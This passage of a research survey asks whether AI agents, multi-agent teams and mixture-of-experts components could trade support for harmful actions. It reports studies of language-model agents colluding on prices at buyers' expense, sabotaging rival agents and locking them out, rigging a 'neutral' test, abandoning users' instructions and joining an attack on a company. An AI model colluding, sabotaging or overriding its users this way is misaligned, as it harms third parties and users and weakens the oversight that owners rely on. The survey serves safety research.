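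Paying a biased opponent more doesn't always help if it can't commit to peace. In an example from Jackson and Morelli, a payment of 8 stops a country from attacking but a payment of 10 does not, because the larger sum strengthens the country so much that attacking is still worthwhile. They also show that citizens may want a biased leader, since other countries will pay such a leader to keep the peace. A principal might tolerate an aggressive coalition among its subagents for the same reason. This works against an unbiased neighbour, but if the neighbour makes the same choice, it can lead to a war that neither principal wanted.

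### Language models that bargain at others' expense

The evidence that language models will make deals that harm a third party is better when the harm is financial. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded in an auction for eight rounds. Each was told to maximise its own profit. They could message one another, but the prompts did not suggest that they coordinate. Sellers still agreed on minimum prices and urged one another not to undercut them, at the buyers' expense.

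Another model, o3, read the logs and scored the games for illegality from 0 to 10. The share that scored 7 or more varied widely:

| Model | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4, without reasoning | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta, without reasoning | 19% |

All the sellers want a price floor, so agreeing on one is not a logroll. Some sellers went further and took turns getting the best sale. One would set its price slightly too high so that another got the sale, and expected the favour back in the next round. Because it relies on a promise of later support, this arrangement is closer to the bargain between A and B. When the experimenter stopped sellers from messaging each other, some made private arrangements with a buyer instead, shifting the harm to rival sellers. Claude Opus 4 confirmed one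 such arrangement six times.

The numbers are rough. The judge was one of the models under test, and a high score for illegal coordination doesn't measure how much the buyers lost or how often sellers kept their promises. The market was also a simplified game in which each trade took place at the midpoint between the two offers, so a seller and a buyer could easily fix a price together. The prompts told each agent that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have made it less cautious. No version of the experiment explicitly banned price-fixing.

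Simulations of armed conflict rarely allow bargaining within a side, because they usually give each country a single agent, as Payne does. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses six fictional nations whose written profiles strongly influenced what the agents did. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with eight nation agents in a 14-day crisis, in which none of the models de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Results like these concern how willing a model is to use force, and can't show whether several agents would persuade one another to use it.

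The teams that Peng and colleagues studied have several agents on one side, but these agents only take positions on other countries' conduct, and the diplomat decides alone, so the specialists have no votes to trade. *From Script to Stage* (2025) simulates the Cuban Missile Crisis and gives its agents their own political stances, which could supply the differing objectives that a trade needs. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which tests whether models keep putting money into a failing investment, has a more suitable decision rule. Two agents exchange three rounds of messages, then either decide together as equals or leave the decision to one of them. An experimenter could adapt this by giving each agent a hostile project and a share of the retaliation for both projects. If the equals approved attacks that each had rejected when voting on them separately, and stopped when the experimenter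 charged them for a twentieth of the victims' losses, they would be acting as A and B do.

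## Teams of language-model agents

Two agents can trade support as A and B do only if each has some say over the other's project. Developers now offer several ways to make language models work as a team, but only some give the members this say.

### How developers build teams

The simplest design has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents and combines their results. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, part of the documentation for its programming tool, describes this design. Each worker has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, and returns its result to the main agent, which manages all the work. The page also describes a looser arrangement, the agent team, in which one session leads but the others can message each other directly and pick their next task from a shared list. Anthropic calls agent teams experimental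 and leaves them off by default, but once a user has turned them on, a team can form without anyone asking for one.

On a panel, several agents answer the same question and a rule combines their answers. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compares three kinds of rule: a vote, discussion until the agents agree, and a judge who picks the best answer. The experiments used Llama 3 models, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between the rules is still useful. Votes can also take several forms, such as cumulative voting, in which each agent divides a fixed number of points among the options and can so show how strongly it prefers one.

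Other agents have ongoing jobs. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a group of agents that maintains a codebase by sorting feedback, planning, writing code, reviewing changes and reporting progress. Each agent has its own task and schedule, while people set the goals and review the output. The guide also warns that, without clear roles, employees end up running their own separate groups of agents that duplicate one another's work. Those agents serve different people within one company, but agents can also serve different companies.

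The table compares these designs with the four conditions for trading support. The verdicts are inferences from how the systems work, because nobody has directly measured whether they meet the conditions.

| Design | Different objectives | Something to withhold | Promises that hold | Costs that fall on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with short-lived workers | Unlikely, because they share one job | Very little | Unlikely, because workers soon disappear | Yes |
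| Voting or debating panel | Unlikely, because all answer one question | A vote | Only if the panel meets again or the votes are linked | Yes |
| Long-running peers with shared memory | Likely if each has its own target | Approval, access or unfinished work | Likely if they keep the same partners | Yes, though they may still be there for the retaliation |
| Agents serving different principals | Yes | Whatever each one controls | Depends on contracts and reputation | Yes, though each principal may bear a share |

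### Why disposable workers have little to sell

An orchestrator that can ignore its workers' answers decides almost alone, so a worker can withhold only effort and information. Withholding these gives the worker little leverage if the orchestrator can easily start another. If replacing a worker lowers the orchestrator's payoff by 0.1 units, no worker can demand more than 0.1 for its cooperation. A replacement running the same model might also refuse, which could stop an attack, but the copies would be refusing because they share an objection. A worker also disappears once it delivers its result, so it can't collect a favour later.

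Some of the rights agents have are weaker than they appear. In Claude Code, a member of an agent team can reject the lead's request to shut down, but the user can stop that teammate by pressing a key. If the lead is in planning mode when it starts a teammate, the teammate has to submit a plan for approval before changing anything, but the software approves the plan immediately, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's edits and commands still go through the tool's permission checks, so those checks, not the lead, can block them.

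An agent's title is also a poor guide to its power. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups had a chief executive whose assignments the other agents were supposed to follow, but having one made little difference to how the groups worked or what they produced.

A shared task list gives agents slightly more leverage, because a task can't be started until the tasks it depends on are finished. An agent that has claimed an early task can hold up every task that depends on it, at least until somebody notices.

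### What an orchestrator can't see

An orchestrator can overrule a worker only if it knows something is wrong. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, compare the orchestrator to an employer who can't watch the staff. In their definition, the orchestrator divides a job, each worker produces an answer from its own information, and a procedure such as voting combines the answers into one result. They call the orchestrator the principal, although it usually has a human principal itself.

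Workers have private information because they read material that never enters the orchestrator's context window, the orchestrator can't tell from a model's internal numbers how it makes decisions, and a worker's explanation may leave out the reasoning that produced its answer. This is harmless unless the agents' goals differ, in which case a worker may misrepresent itself before it gets the job, which economists call adverse selection, or do something other than its job afterwards, which they call moral hazard. Agency loss is the gap between the principal's goal and the actual result.

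Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine. A good find brings in $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds, but the owner can't see how hard the miner works. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard, so the owner pays as little as possible and expects a profit of $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for a good find and nothing otherwise, it becomes worthwhile for the miner to work hard, and the expected profit rises to about $1,433.

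A developer could copy this by scoring each agent on its own results. With several agents, however, bonuses meant to make them work harder could also give them different priorities, which is the first condition for logrolling. For example, one agent might get a bonus for speed and another for security. If each also has to approve the other's work, they could trade approvals.

Rauba and colleagues argue for borrowing economic theory but don't measure trades between agents. The theory offers two kinds of remedy. A decision rule limits what the group can do, and a transfer rule changes what its members gain or lose. In the example with A, B and C, a ban on hostile campaigns would be a decision rule, and charging each subagent a twentieth of the victims' losses would be a transfer rule.

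### Panels usually vote on one question

A panel member could trade its vote for support on another issue, but the panels Kaesberg studied answered exam-style questions one at a time, so there was no other issue to trade on.

Even on a panel with several issues to decide, copies of one model may be too alike to trade. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a new branch of code. In another, more than half of the agents asked to make something impressive built one of two kinds of program. Their similarity didn't make them cooperate reliably either. When agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could talk to one another.

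An agent also has to notice that it has something the others need. Anthropic tested a related ability by giving groups of four agents a choice, such as which candidate to hire. The facts known to every member pointed to the wrong answer, and the facts known to only one member pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. The hard bargainers in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations also seldom noticed that their votes were decisive. As models get better at recognising what only they can contribute, they should become better panel members, but they will also be better able to trade their votes.

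### Peers with their own targets

Agents with standing jobs most closely resemble the factions of Imperial Germany. Suppose an online shop has a sales agent scored on revenue and a purchasing agent scored on the cost of stock, and the owner requires each agent to get the other's approval for everything it does. The sales agent proposes posting false complaints about a rival. The purchasing agent proposes forcing down a supplier's prices with a baseless legal threat. Each plan could lose the whole shop customers or money. Either agent would reject the other's plan if it were considered alone, but might approve it in return for approval of its own. The shop would then be in conflict with both the rival and the supplier, even though the owner set sensible targets.

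Such agents would also find it easier to keep promises. Repaying B was worthwhile for A only if the chance of another round was at least two in three, and agents that review each other's work every day can expect many more rounds than that implies. Changing the reviewers would weaken the arrangement. *CoopEval* reports that repetition is much less effective at sustaining cooperation between language models when their partners vary, and that contracts and mediators work best.

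An independent check would reduce the value of an approval. In another experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in open-source software and review one another's findings. The agents could in principle have agreed to approve each other's weak findings, but a separate arbiter decided whether each flaw was new and real, so a reviewer's approval didn't guarantee success. This safeguard works only if the arbiter examines the flaw itself rather than just counting approvals.

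Long-running agents may still be operating when a victim retaliates, but the risk of retaliation will deter the sales agent only if its score includes fines as well as revenue.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

Agents with different principals can have opposed objectives even if they are copies of the same model. Anthropic told three copies to convert the same program, each into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. In runs with every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work, and some locked the others out of the machine.

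Each model had 120 runs. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never reached a settlement. The more capable Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability didn't always mean less aggression.

The agents couldn't logroll because they disagreed about a single issue, and only one programming language could win. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead settled the disagreement with a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When Rust won, the other agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

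This is some evidence that agents can keep a bargain that nobody enforces. The losers kept their word after they knew they had lost, much as A would have to support B after A's own campaign had passed. The deal left users who had no part in it worse off. If there had been two programs to convert, the agents could have traded, each conceding on the program it cared less about.

Agents with different principals become parts of one composite agent only if they act through something they share, such as a joint venture that makes decisions with the consent of both principals. If two companies' agents join forces against a third company without such a shared structure, they are allies.

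### Looking for coalitions in a cooperative team

The most direct test of whether team members favour one another comes from Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*. They gave groups of agents cooperative jobs, such as dividing up software tasks, transferring hospital patients and scheduling meetings. The agents first discussed a plan, and then each made the choices under its control. Because the researchers knew the reward for every combination of choices, they could calculate how far the group fell short of the best one:

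regret = F(x*) − F(x)

F is the team's total reward, x is what the agents chose and x* is the best joint choice. A second measure of loss is how much each agent could have gained by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. A coalition has an advantage if its members lose less by this measure, on average, than the agents outside it.

The researchers tested nineteen models. In the first version, two agents could talk privately, but nobody told them to favour each other. In the second, the researchers also told them to maximise their combined reward. In the comparison team, everyone used one public channel. Another model rated, on a scale from 0 to 5, how collusive the messages looked.

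| Result | Private channel only | With instructions to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage increased | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The 11 out of 19 in the first column is about what chance would produce, because the pair's advantage would rise for roughly half the models even if a private channel had no effect. Nakamura and colleagues interpret the column as mostly hidden collusion. As they acknowledge, a private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate, so the agents may do better without intending to harm anyone. One exchange they reproduce is ordinary teamwork, in which an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the other avoid duplicating it.

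The second column is harder to dismiss as chance, which would produce 15 or more out of 19 only about once in a hundred tries. But here the experimenters had told the agents to favour each other. What the agents wrote was also a poor guide to what they did. They often planned to collude and then made choices that weren't collusive, which the researchers call collusion on paper. Across models, a higher score from the judge went with a slightly smaller advantage, if anything. The agents may have coordinated badly, or they may have had no choices available that would have carried out their plan. In either case, they would be unreliable partners in a trade.

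In the hospital task, one agent controlled resources that several departments needed. Among coalitions instructed to help themselves without reducing the team's total reward, those that included the resource agent had an average regret of 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those made up only of departments had 0.20 to 0.32. This fits the second condition, since a coalition can do little if its members control nothing important.

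The researchers also had colluding agents try to influence the rest of the team. One tactic was to present an action as a favour and ask for something in return. It sometimes worked, but in the worst case it multiplied the colluders' regret by 2.77, because they all pursued the same task. Misleading advice that sounded helpful was the most consistently effective tactic.

None of this is quite logrolling. In the model of collusion that Nakamura and colleagues use, each member of a coalition maximises

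(1 − λ)F + λG

where F is the team's objective, G is the coalition's secret one and λ is the weight an agent gives to G. All the members share the same G. A and B each have their own, and B dislikes what A wants. The tasks also had only one round of decisions and no memory of earlier ones, so nobody could repay a favour later. An experimenter could give the two agents separate secret objectives and a second round, then measure whether each sacrificed its own reward to help the other.

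Developers seldom report such tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found some basic tests of multi-agent ability in Claude Opus 5's system card, Anthropic's report on the model's evaluations. The only other multi-agent test it found in system cards was Vending Bench Arena.

### Agents that form blocs without bargaining

Agents may also vote together for reasons unrelated to a trade. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families had to elect a leader or vote members out until only a few were left. All the agents won or lost together, and no agent gained from supporting a member of its own family.

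The agents split into factions anyway when they could see which family each agent belonged to. Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with visible labels and in none of the 12 without. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that they were wrong, the agents still sided with others that had the same label. Using colours instead of family names had the same effect. On average, groups with labels took 30 per cent more rounds and produced 55 per cent more text to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent.

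A voting bloc doesn't prove that agents made a deal, since these agents had nothing to exchange. Hiding the labels is a simple remedy for factions like these, but it wouldn't stop a trade between agents that know each other by name.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied whether agents form groups that last. The agents had different skills, and a group's value depended on the best skill it had in each area, minus a penalty that rose with the group's size. A division into groups counted as stable if no agent would do better by moving. In 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all now old, ordinary prompts produced stable groups 41.8 per cent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent, and a prompt that guided them through comparing groups raised it to 73.2 per cent.

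The failures came partly from inconsistent judgement. GPT-4's choices became nearly random when two groups differed in value by less than about 0.15, and some pairs differed by only about 0.08. A logroll with a small margin could fail for the same reason.

The model leaves out the harm a coalition does to others. Each agent cares only about its own group, whereas an alliance between A and B harms C. The model may not even give agents a reason to join forces. In Guo and colleagues' worked example, two agents who team up get 0.10 each, but under the same formula either would get about 0.3 working alone. A group is stable in this model if its members don't want to leave, which is only part of what keeps a political coalition together.

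Voting records offer a more direct way to look for returned favours. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) had language models write laws about AI over five rounds. In each round, every agent proposed a rule and voted for one proposal. The winner got 10 points, and a tie brought 5. The agents had no political views to defend, and they could see all the earlier votes.

Agents that received a vote in one round returned it in the next 16 per cent of the time in groups of ten different models, and 45 per cent of the time in groups of five copies of one model. Part of the difference comes from group size, because an agent voting at random would return a given vote 10 per cent of the time in a group of ten and 20 per cent in a group of five. The copies also changed their votes less often, in 43 per cent of rounds compared with 72 per cent for the different models. Two agents that kept voting for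 each other's proposals because they preferred them would look as though they were returning favours.

The scoring gave the agents little reason to make a deal. Two agents that took turns winning would average 5 points each per round, but every agent would also get 5 if they all voted for themselves. Alliances didn't last long. From one round to the next, agents joined or left the winning side 39 per cent of the time in mixed groups and 36 per cent in groups of copies. Hota and Jokinen ran each same-model group only once per legal scenario and used models that are now old, so the 45 per cent is suggestive at best.

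A group can also turn aggressive because its members want the same thing. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) looked at 100 OpenAI agents that joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. They found that 97 appeared to want the same information, while only 21 appeared to want to help or repay their peers. These findings fit a shared aim better than an exchange of support.

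Dividing up the work may have an effect of its own. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that teams of agents acting as a consultancy or a software company found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. This resembles Snyder's finding that coalitions adopted harsher policies than their members wanted. But these agents had different roles and a common goal, so they don't clearly meet the first condition. Perhaps each agent saw too little of the plan to object, or left it to another agent to object.

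### Trading support for attacks in Diplomacy

Language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers compete for territory and players routinely trade support for each other's attacks. All armies are equally strong, so one army can't dislodge another without help. Players negotiate, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. They are free to break their promises.

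Suppose that in the game Diplomacy, an English army attacks a German army in Belgium. The attack would fail one against one, but a neighboring French army can support it and make it two against one. In return, England promises to support a French attack on Munich next turn. France gives up the use of an army for a turn and strengthens a rival to get something it wants more. If France would have refused without the promise, this is logrolling for external aggression. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that the game is zero-sum (one player's gain is another's loss), yet players still need coalitions to carry out their plans.

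In 2022 Meta's Cicero finished in the top tenth of regular players in an online Diplomacy league. Meta had trained it specially for the game and combined a language model with a separate planning system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that gives ordinary language models a written account of the board and lets them negotiate and fight without special training. A model with 24 billion parameters, small for the time, could reliably finish games, and larger models played best.

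This is good evidence that models can handle the kind of bargain that A and B make, although a joint attack doesn't prove that the attackers made a bargain. England and France might each want a weaker Germany anyway. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) provides a control by running each line-up of models once with negotiations and once without. If models supported one another's attacks much less often when they couldn't talk, bargaining would probably explain the difference. A stricter test would be to make England break its promise and check whether France stops helping.

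The game Diplomacy is weaker evidence about whether models would make such bargains at work, because its rules reward conquest and the players know they are rivals.

### When the traders are parts of one system

In Diplomacy, allies such as England and France have reason to betray each other before the end, because either may attack the other if it grows too strong. But the shop's sales agent gains nothing by defeating the purchasing agent. Parts of one system may therefore be more dependable partners than Diplomacy players, especially if they expect to keep working together.

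Agents on a team also share the consequences. If a court fines the shop, the money may come out of every agent's budget, including that of an agent that opposed the plan, as C did in the example. Germany, by contrast, can take revenge on France and leave England alone, and a power that stays out of the attack may escape altogether.

A Diplomacy player who expects an attack can try to dissuade one of the attackers with a better offer. Germany, for example, might offer England something better than Belgium. The shop's rival is not part of the negotiations and may not know that there is a deal to counter.

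The biggest difference is that a team of agents has an owner who can read their messages, reverse their decisions, change their scores or replace them, whereas nobody can cancel England's orders. A developer can also train the agents together on a single result, which may leave them less to disagree about. The owner still has to recognise a trade, however, and the log may show the same approval whether the purchasing agent thought the sales agent's plan was good or expected a favour in return.

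## Mixture-of-experts models

The members of an AI team are whole models that exchange messages. A mixture-of-experts model is a single neural network in which a small router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. Most of the leading open models of 2026 have this design, as Hernanz (2026) notes in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*. The experts in an ordinary model of this kind can't trade support.

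### How one layer works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router gives every expert a score for the token and keeps the few with the highest scores. Each of these computes an output from the token's representation. The layer adds up the outputs, weighted by the scores, adds the total to the representation, and passes the result to the next layer. If x is the representation, sᵢ the score of expert i and Eᵢ(x) its output, the next layer receives

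y = x + Σ (sᵢ/S) × Eᵢ(x)

where the sum covers only the chosen experts and S is the total of their scores.

Suppose there are four experts with scores of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and the router keeps the top two. Experts 1 and 2 get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and experts 3 and 4 do nothing for this token. If the token's representation is (1, 1) and the two chosen experts output (4, 0) and (0, 8), the layer adds (3, 2) and the next layer receives (4, 3).

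Real models are much bigger. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) has 61 layers with 384 experts each. In each layer, every token goes to six of these experts, plus one that processes all tokens. Across all layers, the model selects 366 of more than 23,000 experts for each token. In the first three layers, a fixed formula selects the experts based only on the token's identity.

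### Keeping the load even

A router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then learn from more data and attract even more tokens. Developers used to prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) argued that the penalty interferes with learning to predict text, and instead gave each expert a bias bᵢ. The router adds this bias to each expert's score sᵢ and picks the experts with the highest totals, but weights their outputs by sᵢ alone. After each training step, the bias goes down by a small amount, typically 0.001, if the expert received more than an equal share of tokens, and up by the same amount if it received less.

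Suppose that for 30 steps expert 2 gets too many tokens and expert 3 too few, while the other two get exactly their share. If the scores for our token stay the same, expert 3 now replaces expert 2:

| Expert | Score | Weight before | Bias after 30 steps | Score plus bias | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.03 | 0.17 | none |
| 3 | 0.15 | none | +0.03 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
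| 4 | 0.10 | none | 0 | 0.10 | none |

In a model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72 per cent more than an equal share of tokens under the penalty and 4 per cent more under the bias method. The model also predicted text slightly better with the bias method.

An expert can attract ever more tokens because of the router's inputs, although the result can look like a faction taking over. Hernanz found such a case in small models trained with a method called Muon, where the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received four to seven times an equal share of tokens early on. The tokens' representations had a large component in common, so the router tended to send them to the same experts. When Hernanz subtracted the average representation from the router's inputs, the overload disappeared and the loss barely changed.

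### Competing for cases

The best reason for thinking that experts have rival aims is that researchers originally designed them to compete. Jacobs and Jordan (1990), in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, made networks compete to learn training patterns, so that each would learn different ones. The following year, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, gave a loss that produces this competition:

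E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

Here d is the correct output for a training case, oᵢ is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. Training moves each expert's output in the direction

rᵢ × (d − oᵢ)

where rᵢ is the expert's share of the sum in the loss. Take two experts with equal weights, one at a distance of 1 from the correct output and the other at a distance of 2. Their shares are about 0.82 and 0.18. The closer expert's share exceeds its weight of one half, so the router learns to give it more weight on similar cases. In this sense, it wins the case.

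But although experts trained with this loss compete to handle each case, both move towards the same target d. A and B wanted different campaigns, so they would need two different targets for the same case.

Losing cases doesn't count as a harm to an expert either, because the training loss has no term for an expert's exclusion. Jacobs and colleagues tested their method on recordings of four vowels, which formed two pairs of similar sounds. Different experts learned to tell apart different pairs, and the system needed about half as much training as ordinary networks. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three experts ended up with practically no weight on any case.

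Present models are even less like a contest between experts. Jacobs and colleagues first considered a loss that compares the correct answer with a blend of all the experts' outputs. They rejected it because each expert then learns to correct the errors left by the others, which makes the experts cooperate and uses many of them for every case. Today's layers blend the outputs of the chosen experts in much the same way, although the experts still compete to be chosen.

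### Experts and the four conditions

Trading support requires parties with different goals. The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model all learn from one loss, which measures how well the whole model predicts text or, later in training, how good its answers are. They do different work, but that alone doesn't give them different goals.

The second condition is having something to withhold. An expert is a fixed calculation that always returns the same output for the same representation, so it can't refuse a token or make its help depend on getting something back. It also has no means of payment, although the bias looks a little like one. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) shows that the bias acts as a price in the problem of assigning tokens to experts, and an earlier balancing method used a simplified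 auction. However, the training procedure sets the bias, and no expert earns or spends anything.

An expert can't keep track of promises itself, because it keeps no record of earlier tokens. Other parts of the network carry information from one token to the next, but they don't record which expert has helped which. An expert can help one in a later layer by changing the representation so that the router there is more likely to choose that expert. Information passes through the layers in one direction, so the later expert can help the earlier one in return only through the text that the model writes. Training would also tend to preserve the link between them only if it reduced the shared loss.

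The last condition is that outsiders suffer much of the harm from an attack and the traders expect to gain from it. The first part would certainly hold if the model attacked somebody, but the second fails because an expert has no stake in the attack or the retaliation.

The experts have no proposal to vote on. If the larger DeepSeek model wrote a threatening email of 500 tokens, its routers and fixed formulas would make about 183,000 expert selections. Each selected expert would adjust one token's representation at one layer, and none would approve or reject the email.

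### What experts specialise in

This argument from the design could be wrong if training had produced experts with goals. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe what hundreds of experts do, based on the passages on which each had the most effect. A second model could use most of these descriptions to pick out new passages that activated the expert described. One expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another completes chemical names with endings such as "-ine", and a third continues patents and legal citations. Others specialize in Iranian provinces and counties or the rules of role-playing games. None of these narrow jobs looks like a goal.

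Other researchers doubt that experts specialise so neatly. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that models use for every subject. *MoE Lens* (2026) likewise finds that models rely mainly on a small set of experts. Constant use doesn't show that these experts have goals, as members of a ruling coalition would.

The word "preference" can mislead in the same way. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 56.2 per cent of the experts in a Qwen model had a measurable preference for Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. "Preference" here means that the router gave an expert more weight on one language than on the other.

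### Switching experts off

How much a model depends on particular experts varies with the layer and the task. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) studied OLMoE, a small model that uses eight experts per token in each layer. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight raised the average prediction error by less than 0.083 nats, the unit of the loss, so most experts in those layers were far from pivotal. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven by 0.431. Across three models, they found no reliable link between an expert's general usage statistics, such as how often the router chose it, and the damage from removing it at a particular token.

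Average error on encyclopedia text can hide large effects on particular tasks. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), removing 70 experts that contributed little to arithmetic lowered a model's accuracy on maths problems by only 14 per cent, but removing the 40 that contributed most reduced it to zero. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that blocking a single expert lowered the probability of time-related outputs by 33.7 per cent, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Answering factual questions can also depend on a few experts. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), switching off experts selected for a question often, but far from always, stopped the model from answering it.

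In these experiments the models lost skills or knowledge. Removing a goal-like unit should instead leave a model's abilities intact and change what it uses them for. Losing the tendency to refuse harmful requests would come closer to such a change. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) identifies "safety-critical" experts by how differently they respond to adversarial prompts, then trains only those experts to produce refusals. But an expert that helps to produce refusals doesn't bargain over them. To bargain, it would have to let through one harmful request in return for the refusal of another that mattered more to it.

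### Experts trained apart and then merged

This conclusion could change if developers trained experts separately on conflicting objectives and then combined them. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues did part of this in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026). They trained experts for maths, code, tool use and safety, using separate reinforcement learning (training with rewards) for the maths and code experts. Each expert had a subnetwork in every layer, so it covered much more of the computation than an ordinary expert does. The researchers then merged the experts with a copy of the original model's subnetworks and trained only the router.

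The merged model kept the experts' skills, scoring 56.2 in maths, 49.9 in code and 94.0 in safety, compared with 55.8, 50.4 and 94.6 for the separate experts. Different rewards can therefore leave lasting differences between the parts of one model. But the experts had little to trade, because adding one hardly affected the others' scores. The conversation score fell from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7, so combining specialists can evidently harm abilities outside their specialities without any bargain among them.

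Some designs start from objectives that do conflict. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, extract experts from models each tuned for a single aim, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (2025) combines a helpful, a harmless and an honest expert. Both methods take a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, much like a composite agent that averages what its subagents want. But these experts can't withhold their share of the weight, as a subagent could. In Li and colleagues' method, the user chooses how much each aim counts.

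Shi, Bhagia and colleagues' *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a common model made of experts that organisations train on data they can't share. Each organisation can withdraw its expert, and the model can run without it. A publisher could threaten to withdraw its expert unless a hospital kept contributing one, but that would be a bargain between the owners, not the experts.

Merging can also destroy the differences that a trade requires. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, averaged the parameters of a maths model and a code model. As they gave the code model more weight, the merged model's score on a maths test fell from about 85 to below 50. When they averaged a model trained to reason at length with one trained to answer briefly, the merged model mostly behaved like whichever had more weight, regardless of the prompt. Training each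 model partly on the other's data solved both problems, but made their training objectives more alike.

DeepSeek-AI also uses the word "expert" for whole models that it trains as specialists in areas such as maths and coding, with separate rewards. It then trains a single model to imitate them. The specialists take no part in running the finished model, so they can't trade inside it.

Conflicting rewards alone would not be convincing evidence of trade. Suppose a merged model contained one expert trained for speed and another trained for security. An experimenter would have to find that the speed expert supported slow security checks only when the security expert supported risky shortcuts elsewhere. It wouldn't be enough that switching off the security expert changed the speed expert's output, because removing any expert changes the inputs to later layers. The change would also have to serve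 the speed expert's objective across many tasks.

### A goal need not sit in one expert

The model as a whole might have a goal even if no single expert does, because what a network learns can be spread over many experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied neurons, the small units inside each expert. For each kind of text, such as code or medicine, they picked the 6.25 per cent of neurons that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15 to 24 per cent.

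Between 66 and 83 per cent of the neurons specific to one kind of text were in just 13 to 23 per cent of the experts, but experts generally contained neurons for several kinds of text. If a model learned something like a goal, the goal could be scattered in the same way, with some of it in the parts of the network that process every token. A researcher who labelled the experts or switched them off one at a time might then never find it.

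## Learned values inside a single model

If training can spread one goal over many parts of a network, it could also spread several conflicting goals. According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, learning from rewards normally produces such conflicting goals in both people and AI systems. They call each learned influence on decisions a shard. If shards could make deals, they could trade support for an attack within a single model that contains no separate agents.

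### How rewards form shards

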